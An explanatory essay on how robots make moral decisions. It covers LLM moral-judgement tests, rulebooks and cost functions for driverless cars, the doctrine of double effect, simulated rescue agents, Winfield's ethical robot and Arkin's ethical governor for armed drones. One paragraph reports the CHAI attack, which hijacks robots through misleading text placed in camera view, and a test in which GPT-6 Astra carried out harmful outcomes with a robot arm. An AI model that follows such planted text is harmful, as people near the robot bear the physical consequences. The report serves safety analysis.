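The favourable evidence comes mostly from written cases. Li and colleagues cite research in which language models matched or outdid ordinary people, and sometimes moral philosophers, at classifying, explaining or predicting moral judgements. Defenders can add that people often cannot state the principles behind their own judgements, so it would be odd to demand this of a machine. On their view, a model that gives good answers across thousands of new cases has learned something about morality, regardless of how it did so.

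Critics reply that the writer of a case has already picked out the relevant facts. Whoever wrote "a child is standing next to the robot" had noticed the child and decided she mattered. A robot has to do that itself, and in the badminton example a model fell back on what usually happens. Text also records what people do and say, which may differ from what they ought to do, as Delphi's answers about the rights of poor people suggested.

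In the experiment with reversed values, the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat good as bad, and its agreement with human judges fell from 83.6% to 33.6%. A critic can say that nobody with moral convictions would drop them on request. A defender can say that the model needed some ability to tell right from wrong to give the wrong answer so consistently. The model seems to be able to distinguish many good actions from bad ones but to have no firm commitment to the good ones.

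It is useful for a builder to know whether a model's verdict changes when a morally relevant fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. ASIMOV tests whether the verdict changes when it should. Some of its questions ask whether to place a finger under an object, and the right answer depends on what the picture shows. In others, a program adds a sentence to the situation that should reverse the answer. A model that fails these tests should not be choosing which casualty to help, though passing them all would not show that it understands morality in the philosopher's sense.

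### Choosing between the network and the model

A vision-language model covers far more situations than a Bayesian network does. The team that built the triage network needed three experts and several rounds of interviews to cover nine findings, and would have to start again for a robot that looks after patients at home. A vision-language model would need only a new description of its job, but nobody would know how well it did that job until someone measured it.

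The network's decisions are much easier to trace. An investigator can find the table that links head wounds to closed eyes, ask the experts why it contains 0.7, and calculate what would have happened with 0.5. A model with a constitution can output the rule an action supposedly breaks, which helps a reviewer, but that rule may not be what produced the answer. Li and colleagues' scoring method has a similar weakness, because correct actions paired with reasons taken from unrelated clips still scored 0.83.

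They also fail differently. When the network lacks information, it falls back on its experts' general expectations, so its mistakes are fairly predictable, though it will report a guess about a head it has never seen as readily as a well-supported finding. A vision-language model can make a confident and unexpected mistake, like the fragile banana. People can also cause its mistakes on purpose. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, describes an attack called CHAI that takes control of robots by placing misleading text where their cameras will see it. It also reports an experiment with attacks on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than those in the NoRA tests. Each of five tasks was tried once, and in all five the model completed the harmful outcome with a physical robot arm.

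A rescue robot could use both. The vision-language model would answer narrow questions that the network's own programs cannot, such as whether a medic is already with the casualty, and the network would combine those answers with the other readings. Before relying on the answers, the engineers would have to measure how often the model outputs yes when the correct answer is yes and how often it does so when the correct answer is no, in dust and smoke as well as in good light. The 80% and 15% in the example above are figures of this kind, and both are needed to calculate the 37% probability after one flag.

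## Choosing an action when norms conflict

Even when a robot knows which norms apply, every available action may break one of them. Suppose an empty driverless taxi detects a pedestrian stepping into its lane. If it brakes, it stays in its lane and has a 0.30 chance of injuring the pedestrian. If it swerves, that chance falls to 0.05, but the taxi crosses the centre line and has a 0.10 chance of hitting an oncoming car and injuring both people inside. The expected number of injuries is therefore 0.30 for braking and 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.25 for swerving.

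These figures are invented, but the situation is realistic. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) mentions a crash in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. Theories of how people resolve such conflicts can suggest what the taxi should do, but its software also needs a procedure that turns the numbers into an action.

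### Weighted costs and hard constraints

Many robots use a cost function, which multiplies each goal's shortfall by a weight and adds up the results. The robot takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose the taxi's engineers give each expected injury a weight of 10 and leaving the lane a weight of 1. The total is 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 for braking and 10 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.5 for swerving, so the taxi brakes. If they raise the injury weight to 100, the totals are 30 for braking and 26 for swerving, so the taxi swerves. Swerving prevents 0.05 expected injuries, so the decision changes at an injury weight of 20, where 20 × 0.05 equals the weight of 1 for leaving the lane.

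Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a roboticist at Iowa State University, objects to this method in the university's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*. She argues that it makes safety one more factor to trade off, and that combining everything into one number hides the trade-off. A defender can reply that a large enough weight protects safety. That works for this swerve, but a swerve that prevented only 0.001 expected injuries would need a weight above 1,000. The defender might answer that a car shouldn't cross the centre line for so small a gain, and many drivers would agree.

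Engineers set the weight of each goal, and a badly chosen weight may make the robot behave badly again and again. In Wongpiromsarn's example, too much weight on efficiency makes the robot drive aggressively. After a crash, an investigator who has only the totals cannot tell which goal was responsible, so the robot should record how much each goal contributed to the total. The engineers can also state the point at which the robot's choice would change, as with the ratio of wasted stops, so that outsiders can challenge it ("one injury is as bad as leaving the lane 20 times").

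Engineers can instead make safety a hard constraint, which rules out every action that violates it. If the constraint forbids any risk of injury, it fails in the same way as "never harm a person", because it rules out both braking and swerving. The taxi is still moving, so its fallback determines what happens next, and somebody may have programmed that fallback without thinking of it as a moral choice. A limit of 0.27 expected injuries would allow only swerving, but nobody would pick that limit without already knowing the figures for both actions.

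Whoever writes the constraints sets the robot's priorities. If a constraint is too strict, the robot keeps resorting to its fallback. Hard constraints work well as long as some action satisfies them, as in most ordinary driving.

### How a rulebook ranks actions

A rulebook replaces the weights with an order of priority. Censi, the mathematician Konstantin Slutsky and colleagues developed the original version at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and the roboticist Emilio Frazzoli, who had all worked on that version, published a full account in February 2026, in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*.

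In a rulebook, a rule r gives every possible outcome a number that measures how badly the outcome breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

Action x is at least as good as action y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x breaks some more important rule less. Suppose the taxi's rulebook ranks safety, measured in expected injuries, above lane-keeping. Swerving breaks the lane rule more than braking does, but it breaks the safety rule less (0.25 expected injuries against 0.30), so it is at least as good as braking. Braking is not at least as good as swerving, because it breaks the safety rule more and no rule ranks above safety, so the taxi swerves.

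If the chance of hitting the oncoming car is 0.13 instead of 0.10, swerving carries 0.31 expected injuries and the taxi brakes.

| Method | Chance of hitting the car 0.10 | Chance 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost function, weights 10 and 1 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Cost function, weights 100 and 1 | Swerves | Brakes |
| Hard constraint against any risk of injury | No permitted action | No permitted action |
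| Rulebook, safety first | Swerves | Brakes |

The rulebook's decision changes at a chance of 0.125, and the cost function's, with a weight of 100, changes at 0.12. A taxi is unlikely to estimate that chance so precisely within a second, so neither method makes the choice robust. The rulebook's advantage over the hard constraint is that it always leaves the robot an action to take. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the notion of an impossible situation, because a robot with only terrible options must still take the least terrible one.

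Two rules can also have equal rank, or no ranking relative to each other. In Wongpiromsarn's examples, staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane's direction have equal rank, while the safety of property and the safety of animals cannot be compared. If one action is better for property and another is better for animals, and no higher-ranked rule favours one of them, the rulebook allows either.

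This freedom is convenient for minor rules but dangerous when the rules protect different people. For example, the taxi might have one rule for injuries to pedestrians and another for injuries to people in cars.

| Order of the rules | Chance of hitting the car 0.10 | Chance 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everybody's injuries | Swerves | Brakes |
| Pedestrians first | Swerves | Swerves |
| People in cars first | Brakes | Brakes |
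| Two rules, not ranked | Either | Either |

When protecting pedestrians ranks first, the taxi swerves even if it will probably hit the other car, which raises the expected injuries from 0.30 to 1.85. Cases like this, where a small gain under a high-ranked rule brings a large loss under a lower one, reveal a bad ordering. Testers can look for such cases by steadily increasing the lower-ranked harm and checking whether the robot ever changes its decision.

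If the two rules are unranked, a planner can satisfy the rulebook by choosing either action at 0.90, so whoever programs the planner makes the decision.

### Adding rules beneath a legal baseline

According to Iowa State University, Slutsky explains how a government and manufacturers could each rank some of the rules. A law might put avoiding harm to humans or property first and leave open whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. Manufacturers could then rank those two rules in either order, as long as both stayed below the rule against harm.

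Censi and colleagues describe three changes that a manufacturer can make to a rulebook without reversing any strict preference it already contains:

- It can add a new rule below all the others. The new rule can separate outcomes that tied before, but it cannot overturn a decision made higher up.
- It can rank two rules that had no order between them.
- It can merge rules of equal rank into one, for example as a weighted sum.

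The last change brings weights back, but only among rules that somebody has declared equally important. Putting a new rule above an existing one does not guarantee that earlier decisions will stand. For example, a manufacturer that ranked punctuality above the law's safety rule could reverse any decision the law had settled.

In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen groups. One of these is a rule against scaring farm animals. They argue that the priorities that concern safety and liability should be set in national and global regulations after a public debate, not chosen by engineers.

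One of their experiments shows why. They gave the planner input as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The car's braking was limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because that gave the car more distance to slow down before impact. When the rulebook prioritised avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault over avoiding those caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was travelling the wrong way.

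Under the second order, the company's car will therefore crash at a higher speed if that keeps it from being at fault. A court might approve of that, but the people in the other vehicle might not, and a passenger would want to know about it before getting in. An investigator can detect this ordering by comparing impact speeds in crashes where the car was at fault with those where it was not.

The law also has to specify how to measure a violation, because a manufacturer that may choose its own measure could keep the legal ranking of rules and still make the safety rule almost meaningless. Censi and colleagues show why the measure matters with a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour. If the rule gives 1 to any trip that exceeds the limit and 0 to the rest, a car that has already gone too fast has no reason under that rule to slow down. Counting the time spent above the limit gives the car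 a reason to slow down at once. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

### How much risk the top rule allows

A strict ranking has a problem of its own. Every journey carries some risk of injury, so a taxi that put the smallest reduction in that risk above all other goals would never leave the garage. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a threshold and counts only the risk above it:

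violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Once an action's risk is within the threshold, reducing it further gives no advantage, and the robot can use lower-priority rules to choose between acceptable actions. In the taxi example, a threshold of 0.30 expected injuries makes both braking and swerving acceptable, and the taxi brakes to stay in its lane. With any lower threshold, it swerves.

She works through the case of a car travelling at 15 metres per second with pedestrians walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Most will stay on the pavement, but one might stumble into the road, and if the car slowed, some would think it was letting them cross and step out. The collision rule measures the square of the car's speed at impact.

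| Action | Chance of a collision | Expected violation of the collision rule | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 0.010 | 1.75 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep speed and move over by 1 metre | 0 | 0 | Lane-keeping |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely, despite seeming cautious, because it encourages people to step into the road. A planner would miss this risk if it assumed that pedestrians behave the same whatever the car does.

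The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, then keeping to the lane, then traffic flow and comfort, which it does not rank against each other. The best action also depends on how much risk the designer accepts. If she tolerates a collision chance of 0.001, the car keeps its speed. If she tolerates less, the car moves over when she accepts one metre of deviation from the lane, and brakes hard when she does not. She can also measure risk by its average, by the worst case, or by the average of the worst few per cent of cases, and under some of these measures the best action is to slow down gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no action is best for every measure and every level of acceptable risk.

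A regulator that publishes the ranking but lets manufacturers set the thresholds therefore leaves much of the moral decision to them. A threshold of 0.001 per group may also sound harmless, but a taxi that passed ten groups a day at that risk would hit somebody about once every 100 days.

The robot also has to find the best action in time. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a planner that works down the ranking of norms and discards groups of actions that cannot contain the best one. If it runs out of time, it returns the best action found so far, with a bound on how far that action may fall short at each level. The bound is valid only if the engineers know how quickly the risk can change between similar actions, which may be hard to establish on a real street.

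Other planners also rank their rules. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2023) rank them so that when a pedestrian enters the lane and the car cannot satisfy every rule, it breaks the less important ones first. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses recorded traffic to test a planner that has five ranked rules and makes a new plan every tenth of a second. When a stationary vehicle blocked the destination, this planner changed lanes and passed it, while an older method stayed behind. The other vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, so the test could not show how they would have reacted to the lane change.

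### Spreading risk among road users

Adding up expected injuries doesn't account for how the risk is divided among individuals. The pedestrian bears all of it if the taxi brakes, while three people share it if the taxi swerves. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich describe a planner they built to take this into account. It estimates each person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. It then weighs the total risk, the differences between people's risks, the risk to the worst-off person and who is responsible for creating the danger.

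For the taxi, the first three measures look like this:

| | Brake | Swerve, chance 0.10 | Swerve, chance 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected injuries | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Differences between each pair of people, added up | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

At a risk of 0.13, the safety-first rulebook brakes because braking leads to fewer expected injuries in total. A planner that gives enough weight to the worst-off person still swerves, accepting 0.01 more expected injuries so that nobody faces a risk above 0.13. People generally think it unfair to put a danger on one person when others could share it, which is a good reason to swerve. But the people in the oncoming car can object that they were safe until the taxi turned towards them.

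A planner has to consider total expected injuries as well as the risk to the worst-off person, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give the total. Suppose the oncoming vehicle is a bus with 30 passengers, each with a 0.10 chance of injury. The worst-off person's risk is still only 0.10, so a planner that minimised only that risk would swerve towards the bus, even though this would raise expected injuries from 0.30 to 3.05.

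The Munich team took its principles from recommendations by a European Commission expert group, but principles of this kind have no set weights. Bad weights would show up in accident statistics, which would show one group, such as cyclists, repeatedly bearing more of the risk, or crashes involving more people than necessary.

### A program for the doctrine of double effect

Neither the rulebook nor the Munich planner considers whether a harm is a means or a side effect. According to the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral philosophy, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that would be wrong to cause as a means. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, one of the leaders of the Navy's project on moral robots, turned the doctrine into formal logic in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). Their program permits an action if it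 can prove roughly the following:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set margin.
3. The agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

In trolley cases, the program permits diverting the trolley and forbids pushing a man into its path.

The taxi's swerve meets the last two conditions, because injuring the people in the other car does nothing to protect the pedestrian. It would fail the fourth if the taxi steered at the other car so that the impact stopped the taxi before it reached the pedestrian. Compared with braking, swerving spares the pedestrian 0.25 expected injuries and imposes 0.20 on the people in the other car, so it meets the second condition only if the required margin is below 0.05. It fails the first condition if the builder has put crossing the centre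 line on the list of forbidden actions, in which case the program rejects the swerve however many people it would save.

The people who write the list and choose the margin therefore set the priorities. They can spot a bad list when the program forbids a trivial infraction that would have prevented an injury. A faulty causal model is harder to notice, because the program will permit a harmful means if the model wrongly represents it as a side effect.

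Like the moral grammar, the doctrine only identifies which actions are permissible, so the robot needs another method to choose among them. An engineer could add "do not use harm as a means" to a rulebook, and the robot would then break that rule only to satisfy a higher-ranked one. Many defenders of the doctrine would reject this because they believe nobody may use a person in this way, whatever the benefit.

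### Ranked reasons that a robot can learn

In all these methods, someone sets the priorities before the robot starts work. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) tries to have the robot learn them instead. The thesis adapts the philosopher John Horty's theory of reasons, in which a reason is a default rule that leads from a fact to an obligation unless a stronger reason defeats it.

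The main example is a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People walk on the bridge, and some fall into the river, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can have two default rules:

- If there is a person in the water, rescue them.
- If there is a person on the bridge, do not push them off.

It applies them in three steps.

1. It checks which facts hold, and so which rules apply.
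2. If it can meet all the resulting obligations, it accepts them all.
3. If it cannot, the higher-priority rule defeats the lower one.

The robot uses reinforcement learning to learn how to move, with one policy for delivering parcels and another for rescuing people. The reasoning unit determines which policy it should follow. A separate component can rule out movements that would push somebody off the bridge.

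The robot learns its reasons from a moral judge, which could be a group of people with a stake in how it behaves. If the robot drives past a drowning person, the judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that as a rule. The judge can correct the priority of two rules in the same way. A hospital's ethics committee could be the judge for the care robot with the morphine, and could decide case by case whether severe pain outweighs the lack of a doctor's approval.

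The moral judge sets the priorities, so the robot can be no better than the judge's corrections. In the thesis's first tests, the judge was a small program with fixed rules. The robot learned the reasons the judge taught it and acted on them, which shows that the parts work together. The tests leave open how the robot would cope with several human judges who disagreed.

One of the thesis's examples also shows how an ordering can go wrong. A robot that ranks rescue above not pushing might knock somebody off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Dargasz calls this reasoning arguably sound. But the push puts a second person in the water, and if the robot has time to save only one of them, it has endangered somebody for nothing. The default rules do not distinguish between a push that is certain to drown somebody and one that only might, and Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and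 their probabilities as a problem for the approach. For the taxi, a rule such as "if there is an oncoming car, do not swerve" would apply equally whether the chance of a collision was 0.01 or 0.90.

The advantage is that a person can read the robot's reasons. If the robot pushes somebody off the bridge, an investigator can find the priority that led to the push and the feedback the robot learned that priority from. This would be very hard with a policy learned only from rewards.

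### Five rescue robots and a second victim

An ordering that looks sensible in a single case can work badly over a whole mission. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) compared five simulated rescue vehicles on 1,000 random maps. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, representing dangers such as fire or flooding. The user assigned one victim to the vehicle, which could carry two people. Any victim still waiting after 45 time units was lost. Entering a hazard cell counted as breaking a norm.

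The researchers ran every map twice. In one version, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time, so the only drawback of entering was that it broke the norm.

| Agent | When a second victim appears | Assigned victim rescued, hazards slow the vehicle | Assigned victim rescued, hazards cost no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Ignores the second victim and drives through hazards | 72.6% | 100% |
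| Utilitarian | Diverts if this raises its utility, through hazards if necessary | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Ignores the second victim and avoids hazards | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Diverts if this raises its utility and breaks no norm | Relatively few | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Diverts only if it can also still reach the assigned victim in time | 81.2% | 81.1% |

When hazards slowed the vehicle, the dutiful agent also rescued the most people on average. When hazards did not slow the vehicle, it rescued 1.54 people per mission. The utilitarian-deontic agent, which also avoided hazards but could abandon its assigned victim, rescued 1.36. The dutiful agent's extra check on its assigned victim therefore helped that victim and increased the total number of people rescued.

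The utilitarian agent counted badly, so this result may not show that keeping one's commitments saves more lives than counting lives does. Its utility function added 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracted 100 for each death, one for each unit of time and a penalty for hazards. To decide on a detour, the agent compared its present situation with its situation just after picking up the second victim. A detour of ten time units therefore looked like a gain of 40 points, even if the assigned victim would die soon afterwards because of the delay. A utilitarian would object that the agent should have compared the whole mission with the detour to the whole mission without it. An agent that did so might have matched or beaten the dutiful one.

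In tests of the norm against hazards, the amoral agent rescued its assigned victim on every map when crossing hazards took no extra time, while the deontic and dutiful agents failed on about 19% of maps. Hazard zones covered up to a fifth of the grid, so many of the victims left unrescued were probably inside one. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues count zero norm violations as a success for the dutiful agent, but a rescue service would be unlikely to praise a robot that let people die to avoid driving through smoke. The researchers wrote the simulation's utility function and made the norm absolute. In a real service, commanders should choose the utility function and decide whether the norm is absolute. If they chose badly, the mission records would show victims whom the robot had located and could have reached, but left behind.

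The dutiful rule resembles the case in which the commander orders the robot to reach victim A and the robot passes victim B on the way. The simulated agent knew every deadline, so it could work out whether it would still reach its assigned victim in time. But stopping to help B lowers A's chance of survival from 90% to 60%, and the commander has to specify the minimum chance at which the robot counts the rescue as still possible. If the minimum is 50%, the robot stops for B, and if it is 75%, the robot drives past.

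## Checking an action before it is carried out

A robot's planning software may work well in ordinary conditions, and rebuilding it around moral norms would be expensive and risky. An engineer can instead leave the planner alone and add a separate check between the plan and the motors. The check allows a proposed action, blocks it or substitutes another. In one early design, Alan Winfield's team in Bristol gave a small robot a simulator that predicts how each possible move would affect others. In another, Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech wrote a program that compares an armed robot's proposed attack with the laws of war.

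### A robot that simulates its next move

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a robot that sometimes risks its own safety to keep a second robot from harm. They used small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square. One robot checked its actions before carrying them out. Another stood in for a person and could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole.

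The check runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats this loop every half second:

1. It takes the position and heading of both robots from a motion-tracking system.
2. It simulates about 30 possible moves, each for ten seconds ahead, and predicts where both robots would end up.
3. It scores how dangerous each outcome is for the robot and for the "person".
4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it passes on the moves that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it passes on the moves that are least dangerous for the person.
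5. The controller carries out one of those moves, and the loop starts again from newly measured positions.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scores with four moves, where 0 is safe and 10 is fatal.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
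| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

A robot that protected only itself would turn left or stand still. The rule selects the collision because a low-speed bump is less dangerous than the fall.

The check worked every time when one robot was in danger. The first robot left its route and approached the endangered one, whose collision avoidance turned it away from the hole. The first robot then continued to its goal.

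The conditions were easy, however. A laptop ran the simulations, the tracking system supplied positions that the robot could not have measured itself, and the researchers had programmed in the hole's location. The simulation also assumed that the other robot would keep going straight at the same speed. Frequent new measurements corrected the small errors this caused, but a frightened person might turn round and run.

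### Why the robot sometimes saved neither

The team then added a second endangered robot, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs. The robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in three, and neither in 14. In those 14 runs it had time to save one, but it started towards one robot and then turned towards the other.

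This happens because the check starts afresh every half second, with no record of which robot it last chose to save. When two robots are in equal danger, a tiny change in position can reverse the choice. The successes depended on chance. For instance, if one robot set off slightly earlier, the check detected that danger first, and the rescue was under way before the check detected danger to the other robot.

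Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought ethicists should decide on it, not engineers. That is a good reason to leave out a rule that ranks the victims, such as children before adults. But the robot failed because it kept changing its choice, and an engineer can prevent that without ranking anybody. The robot could choose at random and keep going unless the other rescue becomes clearly more urgent. Over the 33 runs it saved 22 of the 66 endangered robots. It would probably have saved at least 33 if it had kept to its first choice, since it never failed when only one robot was in danger. Someone would still have to define "clearly more urgent", because the robot must be able to reconsider. Otherwise it might keep driving towards a person whom others have already pulled out.

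A robot that changes direction can occasionally save both of those in danger. Winfield (2016), in *Could we make a moral machine?*, showed a clip of an "indecisive" robot doing this in a later experiment programmed by Dieter Vanderelst. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) wrote that, as far as they knew, only this line of work and that of Susan and Michael Anderson had put any moral principles into real robots. Other research was theoretical or used simulations.

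### How Arkin's ethical governor works

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes Arkin's best-known design, an "ethical governor" that examines every use of lethal force the robot's controller proposes. The governor is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, and it exists only in simulation.

Its inputs are the proposed attack, data from the sensors and targeting software, the limits of the mission, and any outside intelligence. One part of the program turns these into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a medical facility". Another part then works through four questions:

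1. Has the software identified the target with enough certainty? If not, the robot holds its fire and may move to get a better view.
2. Does any prohibition apply? These come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. A single match blocks the attack.
3. Does any order require the attack? If none does, the robot does not fire, even though nothing forbids it.
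4. Can the robot attack in a way that keeps the expected harm to civilians acceptable, given how important the target is?

When a prohibition blocks an attack, the governor reports the reason to the planner and the human commander. The third question makes the design cautious. By contrast, Baxter, the robot that learned rules about ownership, treated every action as allowed unless a rule forbade it.

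In one test, a simulated drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The controller proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. The result was good, but it depended on the funeral's location, since that prohibition would not have applied in an open field.

The prototype limits harm to civilians by rating the target's importance from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no expected harm to civilians or their property, a 2 allows low harm, a 3 or 4 medium harm, and a 5 high harm. These limits were invented for the demonstration. In another test, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected positions from which a bomb would have damaged either building, but approved one from which it might kill the people in the taxi.

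The program starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that keeps harm within the limit. Once it had found an acceptable position for the bomb, it did not check whether a smaller missile, less likely to destroy the convoy, would have spared the taxi. The program therefore keeps harm to civilians within the limit but does not minimize it.

Since the estimates may be wrong, Arkin and colleagues added a program that compares the damage from each attack with the damage predicted. Unexpected damage adds to a number they call guilt, although they do not claim that the robot feels anything. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, until people review the mission.

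In one example, a robot's strike killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, and the robot had predicted neither the deaths nor the damage. Before scaling, the two deaths added 2 points toward restricting the robot, and the failure to predict them added 50. An attack that killed two civilians as predicted would therefore hardly restrict it. The weights were placeholders, but anyone who replaced them would have to decide how much an expected death should count.

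### Can software identify a civilian?

The governor depends on answering its first question correctly. Arkin and colleagues assume that the sensors can identify targets accurately and report how uncertain they are, which they acknowledge was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. If the threshold were 95% certainty, one in 20 of the targets that only just met it would be a mistake, even if the sensors estimated their own reliability perfectly. The governor also uses the same perception data as the controller, so if the software mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle, both will be wrong.

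Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thinks better sensors would not be enough for a robot to identify civilians, because the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code (*The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, 2012). The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. A machine could instead learn the concept from examples, but *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) lists "non-combatant" among the concepts that are hard both to specify and to learn.

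Sharkey also divides proportionality, the rule that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that does the least damage. In his example, software might reduce the deaths at a school from 200 children to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, and he argues that only an accountable human commander should make that decision.

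In the prototype, people have in a sense already solved the hard problem by rating the target and setting the limit on harm, but they did so without knowing about the taxi.

Arkin replies in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that a robot would not need all of a person's moral faculties to do better than soldiers in narrow kinds of situation. He expects this to happen "not soon and not easily". He calls his work "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards.

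This reply is reasonable for identifying civilians, because investigators could in principle compare how often robots and soldiers attack the wrong people. It is weaker for the hard problem of proportionality, which is weighing the value of a target against civilian lives. To claim that robots do this better than commanders, one needs a standard for doing it well, and Sharkey argues that no formula provides one.

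The dispute over autonomous weapons continues. Wood (2025) reports the objection that they would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from others, and a 2026 column in ZDNet Korea calls their compliance with humanitarian law an unsolved problem. *Robots and Respect* argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but that something is still ethically wrong with it. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he could not say whether the Pentagon would use the governor, because researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback".

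### How much time a moral decision gets

Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, points out that moral judgements often have to be made with little time for deliberation. In Winfield's experiment, the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half second, enough for 30 moves of ten seconds each. That was sufficient because the check predicted only one future for each of the other robots.

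If the robot had considered five possible actions for each of two people, each move would have needed 25 simulations, and one round of checking would have taken 12.5 seconds instead of half a second. With four people, it would have taken more than five minutes. Faster computers help, but each additional person multiplies the number of simulations by five. Even during a half-second check, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres.

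Kuipers proposes that a robot act quickly from stored cases and reason more slowly afterwards. Each case consists of a situation, an action, the result and a moral evaluation. In an emergency, the robot finds the most similar cases and adapts an action that turned out well. When it has time, it weighs the consequences properly and stores the new case. More slowly still, it condenses groups of similar cases into rules, which engineers might be able to copy to other robots. This is a proposal and not a tested system. It could fail badly when the most similar case differs in the one respect that matters. For example, the robot might ignore someone lying in a corridor who needs help because the person lying there last time was a medic resting.

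He also wants the robot to examine near misses and look for an earlier moment when a different choice would have avoided the danger. A good driver slows down when a ball rolls out between parked cars, because a child may be running after it. Similarly, before a rescue robot goes where its radio link will fail, it can gain time by asking the commander what to do if it finds a second victim.

Engineers can prepare much of the check in advance, including the prohibitions, the limits on harm and the order of priorities. Some designs for military robots also test the whole mission plan against these constraints before departure. Engineers cannot know the facts of a particular case in advance, such as whether a taxi is occupied, so a robot with half a second to decide should use that time to establish those facts.

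### When stopping does harm

When a check blocks an action, the robot needs something else to do. The governor's default is to hold fire. This usually protects civilians, but it can also lead to deaths, as it might with the suicide bombers in the drone-strike experiment. Arkin told Robohub that he believes the same framework could govern service robots whose behaviour is risky but not lethal. The prohibitions would be fairly easy to transfer, but the default would be harder, because a governor in the care robot would block the morphine that no doctor had approved and leave the patient in pain.

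Stopping is a good default when the robot is stable at rest, its position endangers nobody, and help is coming. A factory arm inside a fence usually meets all three conditions. A car that stops on a railway crossing does not, and neither does a robot that freezes while holding a patient between her bed and a chair. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot may make it fall on the person it is protecting.

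False alarms add to the danger. Suppose a care robot lifts patients 20 times a day, its check wrongly stops 1% of the lifts, and each wrongful stop has a 2% chance of causing a fall. The robot will stop needlessly about once every five days, and these stops will cause a fall about once every 250 days. The engineer has to compare that with how often the check prevents a fall.

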